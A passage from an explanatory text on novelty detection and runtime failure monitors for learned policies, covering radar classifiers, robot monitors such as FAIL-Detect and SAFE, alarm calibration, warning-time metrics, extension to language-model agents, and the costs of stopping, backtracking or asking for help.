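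Li and colleagues recommend first deciding whether a system should detect a change or cope with it. For detection, they want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different source. Such estimates would require some idea of what the other sources look like, and they concede that in fields such as driving, each novel input may be different.

The argument applies fully to a retrieval-based policy that takes its embeddings from a classifier. It applies less to a lender that compares incomes and debts directly, because training hasn't discarded any of those differences, although a loan in a foreign currency would still go unnoticed. Even a poor novelty detector can tell an auditor whether the policy found any close case by its own measure, which the auditor needs to know. A large distance means that the policy is acting on remote cases, wherever the input came from,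 but a small distance is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Novel inputs that cause no failure

Another, more practical reply to the critique is that an operator mostly wants to know whether the system is about to fail, and novelty is only one sign of that. The lender's loan to B failed although the applicant was ordinary, and a policy may handle an unfamiliar input well.

Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, measured how often this happens with radar images of vehicles. They trained networks on simulated images with heavy added noise, then applied Sun and colleagues' detector with a threshold that flagged about 1% of such images. The table gives the range across four networks.

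| Test images | Flagged as novel | Flagged images classified correctly | Other images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without added noise | 48–92% | 92–98% | 83–100% |
| Real, from a similar angle | 16–32% | 52–78% | 76–92% |
| Real, from a steeper angle | 82–96% | 25–80% | 36–100% |

The detector flagged most of the clean simulated images for three of the four networks, yet all four classified over 90% of the flagged images correctly. One network was right more often on flagged images than on the rest. Rainey and colleagues conclude that novelty detection cannot substitute for a measure of performance. The second row of their results is more encouraging than that conclusion suggests, because each network's accuracy there was 10 to 24 percentage points lower on the flagged images.

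The materials benchmark gave similar results. In 111 of its 264 combinations, the network predicted the novel group at least as accurately as the familiar one, so failing to detect the difference did no harm. Where the network did worse on the novel group, distance-based detectors worked better the larger the error was. The best detector's AUROC rose by about 18 points with each doubling of the error. But declining to predict the inputs that a detector rated most unusual gave at most 37% of the benefit of declining the worst predictions first.

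### Monitors that follow a robot's run

A robot gives a detector more data than a single input does, because it keeps producing images and movements until it succeeds or fails. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a monitor that learns only from successful runs. At each step, it turns the latest observations, the planned movements or both into a single score.

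Xu and colleagues compared several scores. One estimates how typical an observation is of successful runs. Another uses a network trained to reproduce the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. The outputs match well on familiar data but tend to diverge elsewhere, so the mismatch serves as a novelty score. Other scores measure how jerky the planned movements are, or whether each new plan agrees with the one before. The learned scores were generally the most effective, and Xu and colleagues report that FAIL-Detect caught failures more accurately and sooner than previous monitors.

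Checking at every step gives a run more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each of 50 steps had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 92% of successful runs would trigger at least one. FAIL-Detect therefore calibrates its thresholds on whole runs. The threshold at each step is the average score of successful runs at that step plus a margin wide enough that a chosen share of successful runs stay below the threshold at every step.

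In some of the tests on a real robot, a person tugged at a towel while the robot folded it, or the towel started crumpled with a spatula beside it. The robot could still succeed in these scenes, so an alarm for every unfamiliar scene would sometimes have been wrong. *SAFE* (2025) makes this objection to novelty detection in general. Its method monitors vision-language-action models, which are large robot policies that follow written instructions and often receive tasks they were not trained on. These models succeed in about 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks and 30–60% at unfamiliar ones, so treating every new task as a failure would often be wrong.

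SAFE instead trains a small network on both successful and failed runs to recognise failure from the policy's internal embeddings. In one policy, the embeddings of failing runs from different tasks clustered in the same region, and one run's embeddings entered that region after the robot dropped a pot. The table compares average AUROC on simulated tasks, where AUROC is the probability that a failed run scores higher than a successful one.

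| Monitor | Tasks seen in training | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, simpler version | 81.4% | 78.0% |
| SAFE, version with a memory of earlier steps | 82.3% | 77.0% |
| Nearest neighbours, by angle | 81.3% | 73.9% |
| Nearest neighbours, by straight-line distance | 80.9% | 69.6% |
| Main score from FAIL-Detect | 79.7% | 71.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.3% | 67.5% |

On familiar tasks, nearest neighbours did almost as well as SAFE, which helps auditors because a neighbour is easier to inspect than a trained network. SAFE's lead was larger on unseen tasks, where training on failures seems to have helped. Even so, an AUROC of 78% means that a successful run received a higher failure score than a failed one more than one time in five.

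SAFE sets its threshold using successful runs of the tasks seen in training. Runs of an unseen task are not exchangeable with these, so the limit on false alarms is not guaranteed for unseen tasks, which are the ones that prompted the research. *FailureSpot* (2026) calibrates the same way and is open to the same objection. *SAFECAST* (2026), which builds on SAFE, tries to address the problem by changing the runs used for training and calibration.

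### How much warning a monitor gives

An alarm is useful only if it comes early enough to act on. *ActProbe* (2026) monitors only the robot's planned movements, on the idea that a robot often hesitates or drifts before it visibly fails, so it needs no access to the policy's internal embeddings. On unseen tasks, its AUROC for early detection was 9% better than other monitors'. In one example, it raised an alarm before the failure was visible, while *SAFE* raised one only when the robot failed.

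Warning times are easy to misread. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a monitor can have a short detection time by raising alarms on very few runs, or on all of them at once. It therefore also uses a score that combines timing with accuracy:

score = ½ · (average share of the run remaining at the alarm + share of successful runs without an alarm)

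The first average covers all failed runs and counts a missed failure as zero. Suppose a monitor catches eight of ten failures, halfway through the run on average, and raises no alarm in nine of ten successful runs. It scores ½ × (0.4 + 0.9) = 65%. A monitor that raises an alarm at the first step of every run has a perfect detection time but scores 50%.

Researchers also disagree about which alarms count. The surgical-robot study counts a failure as detected only if the score exceeds the threshold at or after the start of the failure. *FailureSpot* compares the average alarm time with the average true onset time. An early alarm may be a useful warning or a false alarm that happened to come before an unrelated failure, and an average time cannot distinguish the two.

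Different failures may also need different monitors. Sentinel, described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), divides failures into two complementary categories. According to Xu and colleagues, an earlier version combined a vision-language model with a check on whether successive plans agree. The vision-language model matters for robots that replay demonstrations, because a diffusion policy that repeats one training sequence in an unfamiliar scene may still produce smooth, consistent plans. A monitor that checks only movements could miss this failure.

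### Applying detectors to language-model agents

The k-th-neighbour detector could also run on an agent's memory, because the agent already embeds each task to search for past runs. An operator could log the similarity score of the fourth-closest record as well as the closest, and leave out the retrieved records or ask for help when that fourth score is too low. The text-game agent of Atzeni and colleagues already switches to another method when its best match scores below a threshold.

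Similarity is probably a poor test of whether records will help, though. In experiments by Ferraz and colleagues, records of easy household chores helped little with hard ones, although the two might look similar because they involve the same rooms and objects. A detector trained on an agent's successes and failures, as SAFE is for robots, would measure usefulness more directly if it accounted for how hard each task is.

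### What to do after an alarm

*SAFE* lists three responses to an alarm: the robot can stop, backtrack or ask for help. Each response causes some loss, and when novel inputs are rare, most of that loss comes from alarms on familiar inputs. Suppose each response causes a loss of c and each failure a loss of L. If the policy fails on every novel input and never on a familiar one, acting on the 575 alarms in the earlier example prevents 80 failures, so it is worthwhile only if L is more than about seven times c. If the policy would have handled half of the novel inputs correctly, L has to be over fourteen times c.

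Stopping does little harm when a robot arm is above an empty table, but it can be dangerous when the arm is holding something heavy or when a car is in traffic. The equivalent for a lender is refusing the loan. With the values used earlier, refusing flagged applicants saves money only if more than one in six of them would default. The lender also doesn't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can't learn from those cases.

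If a person spends five minutes on each alarm, the 575 alarms take 48 hours of work, or 36 minutes for each novel input found. The person may not know the answer either, as in the experiment with Kannada digits, and someone who has just dismissed several false alarms may dismiss the next one too quickly. However, the system can store the person's decision and its outcome as a new case of a kind the case base lacked.

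A robot can backtrack only while it can still undo what it has done, so the value of backtracking depends on how early the alarm comes. In the block-stacking run that Pfeifer and colleagues tried to rescue, an alarm in the second half would have come too late. An agent that has sent an email or made a payment may be unable to undo it.

A system can also pass inputs it cannot handle to another program, as CASEY did with its causal model of the heart. This avoids waiting for a person, but the second program has to be reliable on those inputs. If it is a neural network trained on the same cases, the inputs are novel to it as well, and the auditor has no list of neighbours to examine for the decisions that most need checking.
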